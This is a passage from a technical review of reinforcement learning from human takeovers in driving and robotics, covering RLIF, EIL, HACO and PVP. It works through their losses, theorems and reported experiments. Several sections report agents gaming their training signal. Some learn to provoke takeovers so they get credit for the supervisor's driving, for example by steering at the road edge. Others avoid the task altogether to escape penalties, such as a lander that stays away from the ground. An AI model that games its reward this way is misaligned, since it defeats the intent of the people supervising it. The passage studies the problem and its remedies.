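In RLIF, the penalty for a takeover carries back to every earlier step and shrinks slowly. At γ = 0.99, which Luo and colleagues used, a step 15 places earlier still receives 86% of it. Later driving can remove the penalty. If the agent steers left at 30 metres and no one takes over, that action has a value of 0, the actor switches to it, and the values at 45 metres and beyond rise back to 0. If every action at 30 metres leads to a takeover, the penalty remains there and carries back to 45 metres. Given enough driving, the penalty should settle on the last step where a different choice would have helped, whereas EIL's window can't adjust in this way.

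RLIF never penalises the proposal to hold the lane at 15 metres, because the car didn't carry it out. It assigns the −1 to the previous step, which may have been harmless. Luo and colleagues' theory assigns the penalty to the action the person judged, so the algorithm and the theory differ by one step. This probably matters little in their robot experiments, which run at ten steps a second.

### When the driver reacts late

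Suppose the mistake was holding the lane at 45 metres. An alert driver would have taken over at 30 metres, but this driver was looking at a phone and took over at 15. With a one-step window, EIL labels the step at 30 metres as bad and the actual mistake as tolerated. A longer window fixes this if the designer knew how late drivers tend to take over.

RLIF may not cope better in practice, even though its TD loss can carry the penalty back to 45 metres. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested the effect of delay on a simulated lunar lander, with a simulated expert that could end the attempt but not show a correction. RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time with no delay and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. Success was 27% at eight steps and 44% at twelve, but the confidence intervals are too wide to read much into those two figures.

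People can also take over early. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the person as stepping in because of what they expect the robot to do next, before seeing it. An early takeover would make RLIF penalise a step that had nothing wrong with it.

### Can a poor driver be a good judge?

The main argument for RLIF is that the human action need not be good, as long as the decision to intervene is a good one. Spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *Q-OIL* gives this premise some support, since the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of its corrections.

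Luo and colleagues formalise the argument by giving the simulated person separate abilities for driving and judging. The person acts according to one policy but judges with a reference value function, Q_ref, which may belong to a much better policy. They take over with probability β when:

Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

Otherwise they take over with probability 1 − β. Here δ is how large an error the person puts up with, and β is typically 0.95, so some decisions are wrong. The theorem then bounds how far RLIF's policy falls short of the best possible one:

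shortfall ≤ min(reference policy's shortfall, human policy's shortfall) + δε / (1 − γ)

The term ε is the larger of two rates: how often the learned policy's choices differ from the human's, and how often they differ from the reference policy's. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only the human's shortfall, so RLIF's guarantee is at least as good, and it is better when the person is more skilled at judging actions than at performing the task.

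The theorem's assumptions limit this result considerably. The theorem requires β above 0.5 and a learner that fully maximises the takeover reward, and it assumes that neither the reference policy nor the human's own policy would provoke takeovers. The proof shows that any policy that avoids takeovers is within δ/(1 − γ) of the reference policy, so the human's policy must be too. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the human can be at most 10 points worse than the reference on a scale where the maximum return is 100. The case that makes RLIF attractive is a terrible driver with excellent judgement, but the theorem covers it only when δ is large, which makes the bound very loose.

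The experiments are more convincing. The scores below are success rates for the task where a robot hand turns a pen, and for the other tasks they are returns scaled so that a good reference policy gets 100.

| Task | Human's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking robot | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
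| Walking robot | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping robot | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping robot | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, a simulated human who could barely hop trained an agent that hopped as well as the reference. HG-DAgger copied the bad hopping. (Its 54 on the walker with a strong human is partly down to timing, since it scored 113 when random takeovers covered 85% of the steps.)

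However, the value function that triggered those takeovers, Q_ref, was very good. On the walker, it came from a policy at the 110 level. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one from a policy at the 10 level and kept the same weak policy acting during takeovers, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34. The random-takeover results are consistent with this. When the timing carries no information, the walker's score depends heavily on how well the human controls it, with 107 for a strong human and 19 for a weak one.

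RLIF also got good actions from its replay buffer, which started with 10 expert recordings for the walker and 50 for each of the other tasks, all with their rewards set to zero. HG-DAgger trained on the same recordings, so the comparison is fair. But the results don't show that RLIF works when all the human actions in its data are poor.

The real-robot test is closer to that. It began with five deliberately mediocre recordings, and a human operator intervened with a 3D mouse. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in all 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success. So one attentive operator's timing was good enough for two tasks in which each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

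### What RLIF gives up

Because RLIF doesn't reward the correction itself, the agent has to learn by trial and error which actions avoid a takeover, and this takes data. Luo and colleagues' simulations used 100 rounds of five attempts each. When Korkmaz and Bıyık compared methods using only as many takeovers as their own method needed in 15 attempts, RLIF was unreliable on most tasks. They suspect it had too few samples.

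The other problem is that avoiding takeovers may not be the same as doing the task, and more data wouldn't fix that. The highest possible return in RLIF is 0, and a car that parks 200 metres behind the van gets it unless the driver loses patience and takes over. Pronovost and colleagues produced this failure with an expert that intervened only when the lander came down too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. They also prove that, among policies that never provoke a takeover, RLIF's objective amounts to a reward of zero plus a preference for random behaviour.

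Their own method, RIFT, adds a reward for staying close to the policy the agent started with. Agents trained with it landed in about 99% of attempts at every delay they tried. This works because the starting policy, cloned from demonstrations, already included some information about how to land. RIFT hardly improved a starting policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and succeeded about half the time.

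EIL is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem than RLIF, because its human penalty ranks the driver's action above all others wherever the driver acted. But it still treats hovering as tolerated if nobody interrupts. Both methods therefore need a supervisor who intervenes for lack of progress as well as for danger.

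## Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO)

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) on takeovers, with no reward from the task. HACO penalises takeovers and adds a surrogate value function that gives the car an incentive to drive. RLIF also penalises takeovers but gives no positive reward, so a parked car can earn the best possible return. Li, Peng and Zhou all later worked on PVP.

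HACO grew out of EGPO, a method introduced a year earlier in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021). In EGPO, a trained driving policy supervised the agent and took over when the agent's action differed greatly from its own. The agent also received the task's reward, but setting that reward to zero lowered its success rate only from 85% to 79%. HACO removes the reward and replaces the supervising policy with a person.

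The actor in HACO learns to maximise three terms:

actor objective = Q(s,a) + entropy − Q_int(s,a)

Q is the surrogate value function, entropy measures how random the actor's choices are, and Q_int is a second critic that predicts the cost of future takeovers.

### A loss from offline reinforcement learning

HACO's human-action loss comes from Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try actions themselves. Like DQfD's margin loss, CQL is meant to keep the values of untried actions low.

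CQL adds a penalty to the TD loss:

CQL penalty = average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions

Minimizing this penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. Recorded actions also have a reward and a next state, so the TD loss keeps their values roughly fixed, or "anchored", as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes them. The penalty therefore mostly affects untried actions. If it has enough weight, the policy's average estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, so the critic tends to underestimate.

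HACO applies the same idea to each step of a takeover:

human-action loss = Q(s, replaced action) − Q(s, human action)

Like an untried action in a recording, the replaced action was never carried out by the car. Suppose the critic values holding the lane at 0.60 and steering left at 0.56 when the car is 15 metres from the van. The loss is 0.04, and a gradient step lowers the first value and raises the second by equal amounts. When the values reach 0.50 and 0.66, the loss is −0.16, and training keeps widening the gap. DQfD's margin loss would have stopped once the gap reached the margin, but HACO's loss has no target gap.

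The guarantee that Kumar and colleagues prove for CQL doesn't carry over to HACO, because it bounds the true return, which is undefined without a reward. In CQL, the penalty corrects a critic that learns about the task from rewards, whereas in HACO it is the critic's main source of information about the task.

### The TD loss and its entropy term

The full critic loss combines the human-action loss with a TD loss on every step, whoever was driving:

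critic loss = (Q(s,a) − y)² + human-action loss

y = γ · [ Q⁻(s′,a′) − α · log π(a′|s′) ]

Here a is the action the car carried out, a′ is an action drawn from the actor in the next state, and π(a′|s′) is how likely the actor was to draw it. The equation weights the two losses equally, but the paper's settings include a "CQL loss temperature" of 10, which appears to multiply the human-action loss.

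The logarithm term comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose actor outputs a probability distribution instead of a single action. Unlikely actions have a larger −log π, so the term adds a bonus to the target when the actor still spreads probability over many actions, and α scales this bonus. With γ = 0.9, a next value of 1 and a bonus of 0.1, the target is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, compared with 0.90 without the bonus.

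Li and colleagues include the bonus to help high values spread to earlier states. An agent that settles early on a narrow range of actions rarely reaches the states where the person has shown what to do, so the high values there seldom spread. Because of the bonus, HACO's values don't reflect only human choices. Even before the first takeover, the critic learns to assign higher values to states where the actor's choice of action is more random.

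### Why an agent would provoke takeovers

Propagation can also give high values to actions that lead the car into trouble, because values spread back from the person's actions, and the person acts when the car is in trouble. Suppose a driver takes over whenever the car comes close to the edge of the road, and steering back from there has a value of 1. With γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, drifting towards the edge from two steps away has a value of 0.81. Driving straight has a value of only 0.35 if it leads to the next takeover after ten steps, so an actor that maximises Q will drift towards the edge.

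Li and colleagues say the problem arises because Q describes the mixed driving of the agent and the person during training, so the agent can raise its surrogate value by making the person drive. Peng, Mo and colleagues tried a +1 reward for human actions, but it failed for a similar reason.

The agent did behave this way when Li and colleagues removed Q_int from the actor's objective. It drove straight at the road boundary, and in tests without a supervisor its success rate was 0.00.

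That version had only one training run, because each run takes a person's time. EGPO provides better evidence that the failure wasn't a fluke. When Peng, Li and colleagues removed its penalty for takeovers, the agent headed for the road edge, and its test success rate averaged 0.00 over five runs. The incentive was slightly different, because the EGPO agent collected the task's reward while its supervisor drove. A real reward therefore doesn't prevent the problem if the agent gets credit for its supervisor's driving.

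### Charging for takeovers by direction

HACO's remedy is to charge the agent for the proposal that triggered the takeover. The charge depends on the angle between the agent's action and the human's, each written as a vector of steering and throttle:

cost = 1 − (agent's action · human action) / (length of agent's action × length of human action)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle, so the cost runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions.

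In this example, positive steering is left and negative throttle is braking. At 15 metres from the van, the agent proposes (0, 0.8), straight ahead with plenty of throttle. The person takes over with (0.6, −0.8), steering left and braking. The dot product is 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.64, and the vectors have lengths 0.8 and 1.0. The cosine is therefore −0.64 / 0.8 = −0.8, and the cost is 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8.

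Other pairs give less intuitive results:

| Agent's proposal | Human action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| straight, throttle (0, 0.8) | left, braking (0.6, −0.8) | 1.80 |
| straight, throttle (0, 0.8) | left, throttle (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 |
| slightly right, full throttle (−0.1, 1.0) | slightly left, full throttle (0.1, 1.0) | 0.02 |
| half as much left and braking (0.3, −0.4) | left, braking (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |

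The cost roughly measures how much the agent and the person disagree, but it is a poor measure of danger because it compares only the directions of their action vectors. An agent that brakes half as hard as the person incurs no cost, even if braking that weakly would have caused a crash. Steering slightly the wrong way also adds almost no cost when both are accelerating hard.

The agent pays only at the first step of a takeover, on the reasoning that this proposal was what the person objected to. Later proposals in the same takeover are free. Q_int adds up the costs in the usual way:

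Q_int(s,a) = cost + γ · Q_int(s′,a′)

With HACO's γ of 0.99, a cost of 1.8 at the takeover counts as 1.78 one step earlier and 1.76 two steps earlier, if the agent would still make the same proposal. The cost can therefore offset the high surrogate value of drifting towards the edge.

Unlike Q, Q_int has a TD target for the agent's replaced actions, because it predicts takeovers in a car that a person supervises. When the agent in that car proposes to hold the lane at 15 metres, the person takes over and recovers, and the data contain that recovery.

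### What happens when the driver reacts late

Li and colleagues rejected the simpler scheme of assigning a flat cost of 1 to every takeover because people react late. By the time the person turns the wheel, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat cost would penalise the correction.

In the example of the driver looking at a phone, the mistake came at 45 metres and the takeover at 15. Suppose that by the takeover the agent is proposing (0.5, −0.7) and the person does (0.6, −0.8). The two actions point in almost the same direction, so the cosine cost is below 0.001, whereas the flat cost would be 1. The cosine cost therefore barely penalizes the good proposal, but it doesn't shift the penalty to the mistake at 45 metres, which goes unpenalized if the agent has fully corrected itself by the takeover.

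Li and colleagues tested the flat cost and two other changes, with these results on unseen maps:

| Version | Test return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 349 | 0.83 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.40 |
| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.00 |
| No penalty for takeovers | 85 | 0.00 |

With the flat cost, the agent never moved from its starting point. Li and colleagues blame badly timed takeovers, which made it hard for the agent to learn which driving was acceptable. However, a flat cost of 1 is much larger than the cosine cost whenever the human's and agent's actions roughly agree. The agent may have stayed put because the penalty outweighed any surrogate value it gained by driving, which is the parked-car failure again. A run with a flat cost of 0.1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

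Human supervisors got better results by stepping in often and briefly than by stepping in rarely and driving for a long stretch. Long takeovers contain plenty of human actions but few moments when the human first steps in, so the agent gets little information about which of its proposed actions were unacceptable. Like the other changes, the switch to fewer, longer takeovers was tested in a single run.

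### An hour at the wheel in MetaDrive

The main experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road layouts automatically. The agent trained on 50 maps and was tested on 50 others, among moving traffic, cones and warning triangles. It received its own speed and heading, directions to the destination and 240 distance readings, and it controlled steering, acceleration and braking. One person sat at a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over.

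Each HACO run lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The person drove for an average of 8,316 of those steps, and the takeover rate fell during training. The HACO figures below are averages over three runs.

| Method | Training data (steps) | Crashes in training | Test success | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 |
| SAC, with a penalty for crashes | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.82 ± 0.18 | 0.73 |
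| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| CQL on recorded human driving | 36,000 | – | 0.11 | 6.82 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | – | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |

HACO matched SAC's success rate with about 3% as much driving and 1% as many crashes during training. Most of the difference in crashes comes from the shorter training, since supervision reduced the crash rate only from about 2.8 per thousand steps with SAC to about 1.0 with HACO. The total number of crashes matters more than the rate to someone sitting in the car, however. The trained HACO agent still drove much worse than the person who trained it.

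The results for behaviour cloning and CQL understate what those methods can do, because they had only one hour of human driving to learn from. In the EGPO experiments, on a similar MetaDrive task, behaviour cloning reached 57% success and CQL 72% with 250,000 steps of data from a trained policy. HACO's advantage is that it makes good use of one hour of a person's time.

Other runs of HACO give mixed support. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car, reports 0.83 ± 0.07 for its own three runs of HACO. Its figures for another baseline, CPO, are identical to those of Li and colleagues, so its table is not entirely a new replication. Peng, Mo and colleagues got only 0.14 from HACO when the supervisor used a keyboard. *HAIM-DRL* also reuses HACO's cosine cost. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) does too and, like HACO, applies it only to the first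 step of a takeover.

### The safety guarantee

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on danger during training:

expected failures ≤ [ ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

Later failures count for less, as later rewards do. The person takes an unsafe action with probability at most ε per step, κ limits how often they let an unsafe action by the agent pass, and K measures how wide a range of actions they tolerate. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and K = 1, the bound is about 0.21 failures.

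The proof doesn't support a bound that tight. Its next-to-last line contains ε where the final result has ε², and no step justifies the change. With ε, the same numbers give a bound of about 10, out of a possible 100. Both bounds apply only while an attentive person is supervising, so neither limits how often the trained agent crashes on its own.

### CARLA and over-cautious driving

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in CARLA, with a top-down image of the road as input. They trained HACO in one simulated town for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and tested it in another. HACO succeeded in 35% of its drives. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the same success rate after 500,000 steps. HACO also had far fewer safety violations, with 11.8 compared to 80.8 for PPO. HACO can therefore learn from images quickly, but neither agent could drive reliably in the new town.

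Pictures of the learned values in MetaDrive suggest that what the critic learned from the person's choices spread to other states. Li and colleagues placed the car at different points in four road scenes and coloured each point by its surrogate value. Values were low around cones and next to a merging car. In one scene, the agent could pass a vehicle on either side, and the values were much higher on the right, the side the person preferred. Four selected scenes aren't strong evidence, but the passing scene shows how a driver's habit can affect the values the critic learns.

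HACO's agents also had a more harmful habit of driving slowly and giving way too often at junctions. Li and colleagues trace this to the takeovers, in which the person usually rescued the car by slowing it down. Braking was often right in those emergencies, but the agent mainly saw the person drive then, so it learned to brake in ordinary traffic too.

The MetaDrive scores are consistent with this. SAC and HACO reached the destination about equally often, but SAC had a higher average return (387 versus 349) under a reward that includes speed. HACO never received that reward during training, so slow driving was corrected only when a supervisor took over to speed the car up.

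## How Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) works

HACO's critic can widen the gap between the values it gives to human actions and to the agent actions they replace without limit, and HACO needs a second critic to stop the agent from provoking takeovers. Largely the same group presented Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. PVP gives the critic fixed targets and removes the second critic. Peng, Mo and colleagues designed it to fix three faults they had seen in HACO: jittery driving, forgetting, and difficulty learning rare but crucial behaviour.

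PVP slightly modifies TD3 for continuous actions or DQN for discrete ones. It adds value labels to the critic's loss, removes the reward from the TD loss, samples human and agent data equally, and lets the agent act without random noise.

### One step of training

The program keeps two replay buffers. The human buffer stores the steps where the human took over, with both the human action and the replaced action. The agent buffer stores the steps the agent drove itself. In the pseudocode, a_H is the human action, a_R is the replaced action, and N is the batch size.

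```
start with an empty human buffer and an empty agent buffer
at every step:
    the agent proposes an action a in state s
    if the person is holding the takeover button:
        carry out a_H and observe s′
        store (s, a_H, a_R = a, s′) in the human buffer
    else:
        carry out a and observe s′
        store (s, a, s′) in the agent buffer
    draw N/2 records from each buffer
    critic: reduce label loss (human records) + TD loss (all records)
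    actor:  raise Q(s, actor(s)) on all records
            (DQN has no actor and takes the action with the highest Q)
    move the target network slightly towards the critic
```

In MetaDrive, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and training starts after N = 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving. It then makes one update per step, so the policy changes while the person supervises it.

Peng, Mo and colleagues advised their participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely by themselves. The human buffer therefore contains ordinary driving as well as rescues.

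The actor never trains directly on the human action. It learns to steer left only because the critic assigns that action a higher value. Peng, Liu and Zhou later saw this as a weakness and added their cloning term to keep the policy closer to the person's driving.

### The labels and the reward-free TD loss

For each human record, the critic's loss includes:

label loss = (Q(s,a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_R) + 1)²

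For every record, it also includes:

TD loss = (Q(s,a) − γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′,a′))²

Here a is the action the car carried out, which during a takeover is the human action.

In the earlier example, the car is 15 metres from the van, and the values are 0.56 for steering left and 0.60 for holding the lane. The label loss is (0.56 − 1)² + (0.60 + 1)² = 0.19 + 2.56 = 2.75. Nearly all of it comes from holding the lane, whose value is much further from its label of −1 and so gets a larger gradient. The gradient for each value shrinks as the value approaches its label, whereas the gradients from HACO's loss stay the same size however far apart the two values are.

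Peng, Liu and Zhou write the labels as +B and −B and set B to 1, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary. Doubling B would double every value in an ideal critic and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. This is true only because the TD loss contains no reward. If it did, a label of 1 would be tiny compared with the values in MetaDrive, where a good run earns about 350 points of reward.

The labels can also contradict each other. Late in a takeover, the agent may propose the same action the person is taking, so that action gets both +1 and −1. The loss is then (Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² = 2Q² + 2, which is smallest at Q = 0. Training therefore doesn't push the value of a good proposal down to −1 just because the person is still in control. However, the value of the person's own action also ends up near 0 on that record, when it should be near 1.

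### Why tolerated steps stay in the data

Unlike HG-DAgger, PVP keeps the steps in which the agent drove, because they show how one state leads to the next. Peng, Mo and colleagues also interpret the lack of a takeover as approval, but this interpretation doesn't affect the loss.

PVP gives a tolerated step no bonus for passing without a takeover, whereas EIL requires the value of such a step to be at least B. In PVP, a tolerated step's value depends entirely on the labelled states it leads to. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a fully propagated label of 1 contributes about 0.90 to the value one second earlier, 0.61 five seconds earlier and 0.37 ten seconds earlier.

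Peng, Liu and Zhou point out that copying the tolerated steps would bring back cloning's accumulating errors and EIL's hand-tuned cut-off. The TD loss needs no cut-off because the agent can learn from a bad step without being trained to imitate it. If holding the lane at 30 metres leads to a state where every known option is poor, the value of holding the lane there falls too.

Keeping the agent's steps seems to help. When Peng, Mo and colleagues left out the agent buffer in CARLA, the success rate fell from 73% to 33%, although the 33% appears to come from a single run.

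### Equal sampling

As the agent improves, the person takes over less often, so human records make up a shrinking share of the data. HACO keeps all data in one buffer and samples it uniformly. Peng, Mo and colleagues saw policies that sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode, even after the person had demonstrated it several times. This initial acceleration takes only a moment, so the buffer contained few examples of it.

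Suppose the car has driven 10,000 steps. The person drove 500 of them, including 10 steps of pulling away. A uniform batch of 100 contains about five human records, and only about one batch in ten includes a record of pulling away. PVP draws 50 records from each buffer, so a batch contains one record of pulling away on average. Each human record is drawn 19 times as often as each agent record.

Equal sampling does not correct imbalance within the human buffer. If the person also spent 400 steps cruising down a straight road, cruising steps still outnumber pulling-away steps by 40 to 1. Equal sampling also repeats mistaken takeovers as often as good ones, which is reasonable only if mistakes are rare.

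*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still follows this practice, training robot arms on batches drawn equally from the human data and the record of all steps.

### Acting without random noise

PVP switches off DQN's occasional random moves and always takes the action with the highest value. The TD3 version likewise uses the actor's action unchanged.

PVP doesn't add random noise to the agent's actions because participants found a noisy agent exhausting to supervise. They had to watch for and correct its random movements. Noise would also make the labels less accurate. If a random movement triggered a takeover, PVP would assign the −1 to an action that the policy hadn't chosen and might never choose again.

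An agent without noise explores less. New experience has to come from changes in the policy, from varied starting positions and traffic, and from the person, who steers the car into states the agent wouldn't have reached. This probably works well for driving, where people can show what to do, but it gives the agent little chance of finding a better solution than the person's.

### Conservative Q-Learning with a brake

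Multiplying out the label loss shows how closely PVP is related to HACO:

(Q(s,a_H) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_R) + 1)² = 2 · [Q(s,a_R) − Q(s,a_H)] + Q(s,a_H)² + Q(s,a_R)² + 2

The expression in square brackets is the human-action loss that HACO takes from Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). The two squared terms penalize large values, and the final 2 is a constant that doesn't affect training. With the values from the van example, the right-hand side is 0.08 + 0.31 + 0.36 + 2 = 2.75, as before.

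The squared terms give PVP's loss a minimum, which HACO's loss lacks. PVP's loss is smallest when the human action has a value of 1 and the replaced action has a value of −1, a gap of 2.

The squared terms also fix the overall level of the values. The CQL term doesn't, because raising both values by 10 leaves their difference unchanged. The reward-free TD loss barely penalizes such a shift either. If every value is 10, each target is 9.9, and the loss per step is only (10 − 9.9)² = 0.01, while the squared terms for two values of 10 add 10² + 10² = 200.

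Propagation doesn't undo this limit. If every value lies between −1 and 1, every TD target lies between −0.99 and 0.99.

The limit is soft, however, and applies only to recorded actions. The network can still assign 1.4 to a steering angle that nobody has tried, and training pushes the actor towards such high-valued actions. Ordinary CQL lowers the values of whatever actions the current policy favours, whereas PVP lowers only those of the replaced actions in its buffer. If the actor moves from one bad action to another, the new one gets no low label until the person takes over again.

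Bounded values matter most when people give extreme inputs. Participants with a gamepad tended to push the stick to its limit. According to Peng, Mo and colleagues, an unbounded loss keeps reinforcing such actions, and the agent quickly learns to steer the same way. When they replaced PVP's label loss with the plain CQL term in CARLA, the success rate fell to 27%.

### Why the labels aren't rewards

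Peng, Mo and colleagues rejected using +1 and −1 as rewards because the agent's replaced action has no observed next state, and because with only the +1 reward, their agent learned to provoke takeovers.

The first half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a designer could pretend that the replaced action ended the episode with a reward of −1. The TD target would then be −1, with no next state needed, and the squared error would be (Q(s,a_R) + 1)², which is PVP's label loss. A label of −1 is therefore equivalent to a reward of −1 on an imaginary final step. Peng, Mo and colleagues rule out only a reward of −1 followed by a real next state.

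The more important difference is on the human side, because rewards, unlike labels, add up over a takeover. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of +1 per step, a 25-step takeover has a value of about 22 at its start, and a 250-step takeover has a value of about 92. With labels, both have a value of about 1, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the takeover.

### What is left of the incentive

The labels don't completely remove the agent's incentive to provoke takeovers, because many of the states labeled +1 are ones where the person took over. Li, Peng and Zhou penalized HACO's agent for takeovers because of the same problem.

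HACO's critic also lowers the value of agent actions that the human replaces, so this alone isn't enough to prevent the problem. PVP doesn't penalize takeovers, yet its agents reached the destination in 86% of MetaDrive tests.

Two features of PVP might explain this. The limit on values makes a rescue worth at most about 1, and the episodes that people drove from start to finish also label ordinary driving +1. If staying in the middle of the lane already has a value near 1, the agent has little to gain by drifting to the edge. This explanation is a guess, because the ablations by Peng, Mo and colleagues include neither a version with a takeover penalty nor one without the opening episodes of human driving.

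A milder form of the problem could also persist without lowering the success rate. Once the agent has learned how the person recovers, it can drift towards the edge and correct itself without the person needing to intervene. The car then weaves but still reaches its destination.

A task reward doesn't remove the incentive either, as with EGPO. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same effect in robots that get a reward for finishing a task. When a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the TD loss also credits the bad steps that made the rescue necessary.

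### The bound on undesired actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the car does something the person wouldn't want during training:

expected undesired actions ≤ (κ + ε · ψ) / (1 − γ)

The left-hand side is a discounted count, as in HACO's bound. The learning algorithm never observes which actions are undesired.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | chance per step that the agent proposes an undesired action and the person lets it pass | 0.002 |
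| ε (epsilon) | chance that the human action is itself undesired | 0.01 |
| ψ (psi) | takeover rate | 0.3 |
| γ (gamma) | discount factor | 0.99 |

The example's κ of 0.002 would fit an agent that proposes an undesired action on 10% of steps and a person who misses 2% of those proposals. The bound is then (0.002 + 0.01 × 0.3) / 0.01 = 0.5. On the same scale, a car that took an undesired action at every step would score 100. Without discounting, the same rates allow about five undesired actions in a drive of 1,000 steps.

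The proof bounds what each step adds to the total. Either the agent drives and the person lets an undesired action pass, which adds at most κ, or the person drives and makes a mistake, which adds at most ε · ψ. Summing these bounds over the discounted steps gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The proof has a gap, though. The assumptions define κ and ε as averages over the states a person would reach by driving alone, but the proof applies them to the states that the person and agent reach together. These shared states include more emergencies, in which people are likely to make more mistakes. If the person errs in 10% of takeover steps instead of 1%, the bound in the example rises from 0.5 to 3.2. Measuring κ over the shared drive, and ε only over the takeover steps in that drive, would close the gap.

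*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser bound for a later version of PVP that keeps the labels but has the critic estimate a distribution of values. This bound includes the full ε regardless of the takeover rate and adds a term in ε², as HACO's does.

PVP's bound applies only while the person and agent drive together. The labels, the losses and the critic don't appear in it, so it would also hold for an agent that learned nothing, as long as the person kept catching its mistakes. Once the person leaves, nobody blocks the agent's undesired proposals. In the example, κ becomes the agent's full error rate of 10%, ψ becomes zero, and the bound rises from 0.5 to 10.

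## The values four losses produce in one small example

PVP doesn't penalise takeovers, yet it trains the critic to give high values in states where a person took over. A small calculation, which isn't from any of the papers, shows how much of that value is passed back to the driving that led to the takeover. It compares a reward of +1 for each human action with HACO's linear loss, PVP's squared loss and DQfD's margin loss.

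### Three states and one takeover

The car is 45 metres from the van at position A, 30 metres at B and 15 metres at C. The agent holds its lane at A and B. At C it proposes to hold its lane again, but the person takes over and steers left, and the episode ends.

The critic is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and every entry starts at zero. There is no task reward, the discount γ is 0.9, and the end of the episode has a value of 0. The TD loss and the human-action loss have equal weight. The example omits the entropy bonus and takeover penalty from HACO's loss.

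Training continues until the entries stop changing and the target network matches them. By then, steering left has the highest value at C whenever the training signal distinguishes between the actions. If Q is the value of steering left at C, the value of holding the lane is therefore 0.9Q at B and 0.81Q at A, so only Q remains to be calculated. Its TD target is 0 unless the human action earns a reward.

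- **+1 reward:** the TD target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and no other loss applies, so Q = 1.
- **HACO's linear loss:** the terms containing Q are Q² − Q. Their slope, 2Q − 1, is zero at Q = 0.5.
- **PVP's squared loss:** the terms are (Q − 1)² + Q². Their slope, 4Q − 2, is also zero at Q = 0.5, halfway between the label and the TD target.
- **Margin loss:** the TD loss is zero at Q = 0, and the margin loss is zero once every other action at C is at least the margin lower. Both can be zero at once, so Q = 0.

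| Training signal | Steer left at C (human) | Hold lane at B | Hold lane at A | Hold lane at C (replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | untrained |
| HACO's linear loss | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | falls without limit |
| PVP's squared loss | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | −1 |
| Margin loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least the margin below 0 |

The last column differs so much because the car never held its lane at C. Only the human-action loss, if there is one, can change that entry. With the margin of 0.8 that Hester and colleagues used, the margin loss would stop changing it at −0.8.

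Nobody braked at C or proposed it, so that action keeps its starting value under every signal except the margin loss. A starting value of zero is harmless, but if it had been 0.7, the agent would rank braking above the human action under both HACO's and PVP's losses.

The table also leaves out a temporary phase in PVP's TD3 version. While the actor still proposes to hold its lane at C, the value at B moves toward 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and the value at A toward −0.81. These negative values are useful because the agent can't yet handle C and should avoid it. They turn positive only after the actor learns to steer left.

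### A takeover that never ends

HACO's and PVP's losses give the human action the same value above only because the takeover lasts a single step. Suppose instead that a person drives around an endless loop, so every human step leads to an identical one. With γ = 0.99, the discount used in both methods' experiments, the TD target is 0.99Q plus any reward.

| Training signal | Equation for the settled value | Value |
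|---|---|---|
| +1 reward | Q = 1 + 0.99Q | 100 |
| HACO's linear loss | Q = 0.5 + 0.99Q | 50 |
| PVP's squared loss | Q = (1 + 0.99Q) / 2 | about 0.99 |
| Margin loss | Q = 0.99Q | 0 |

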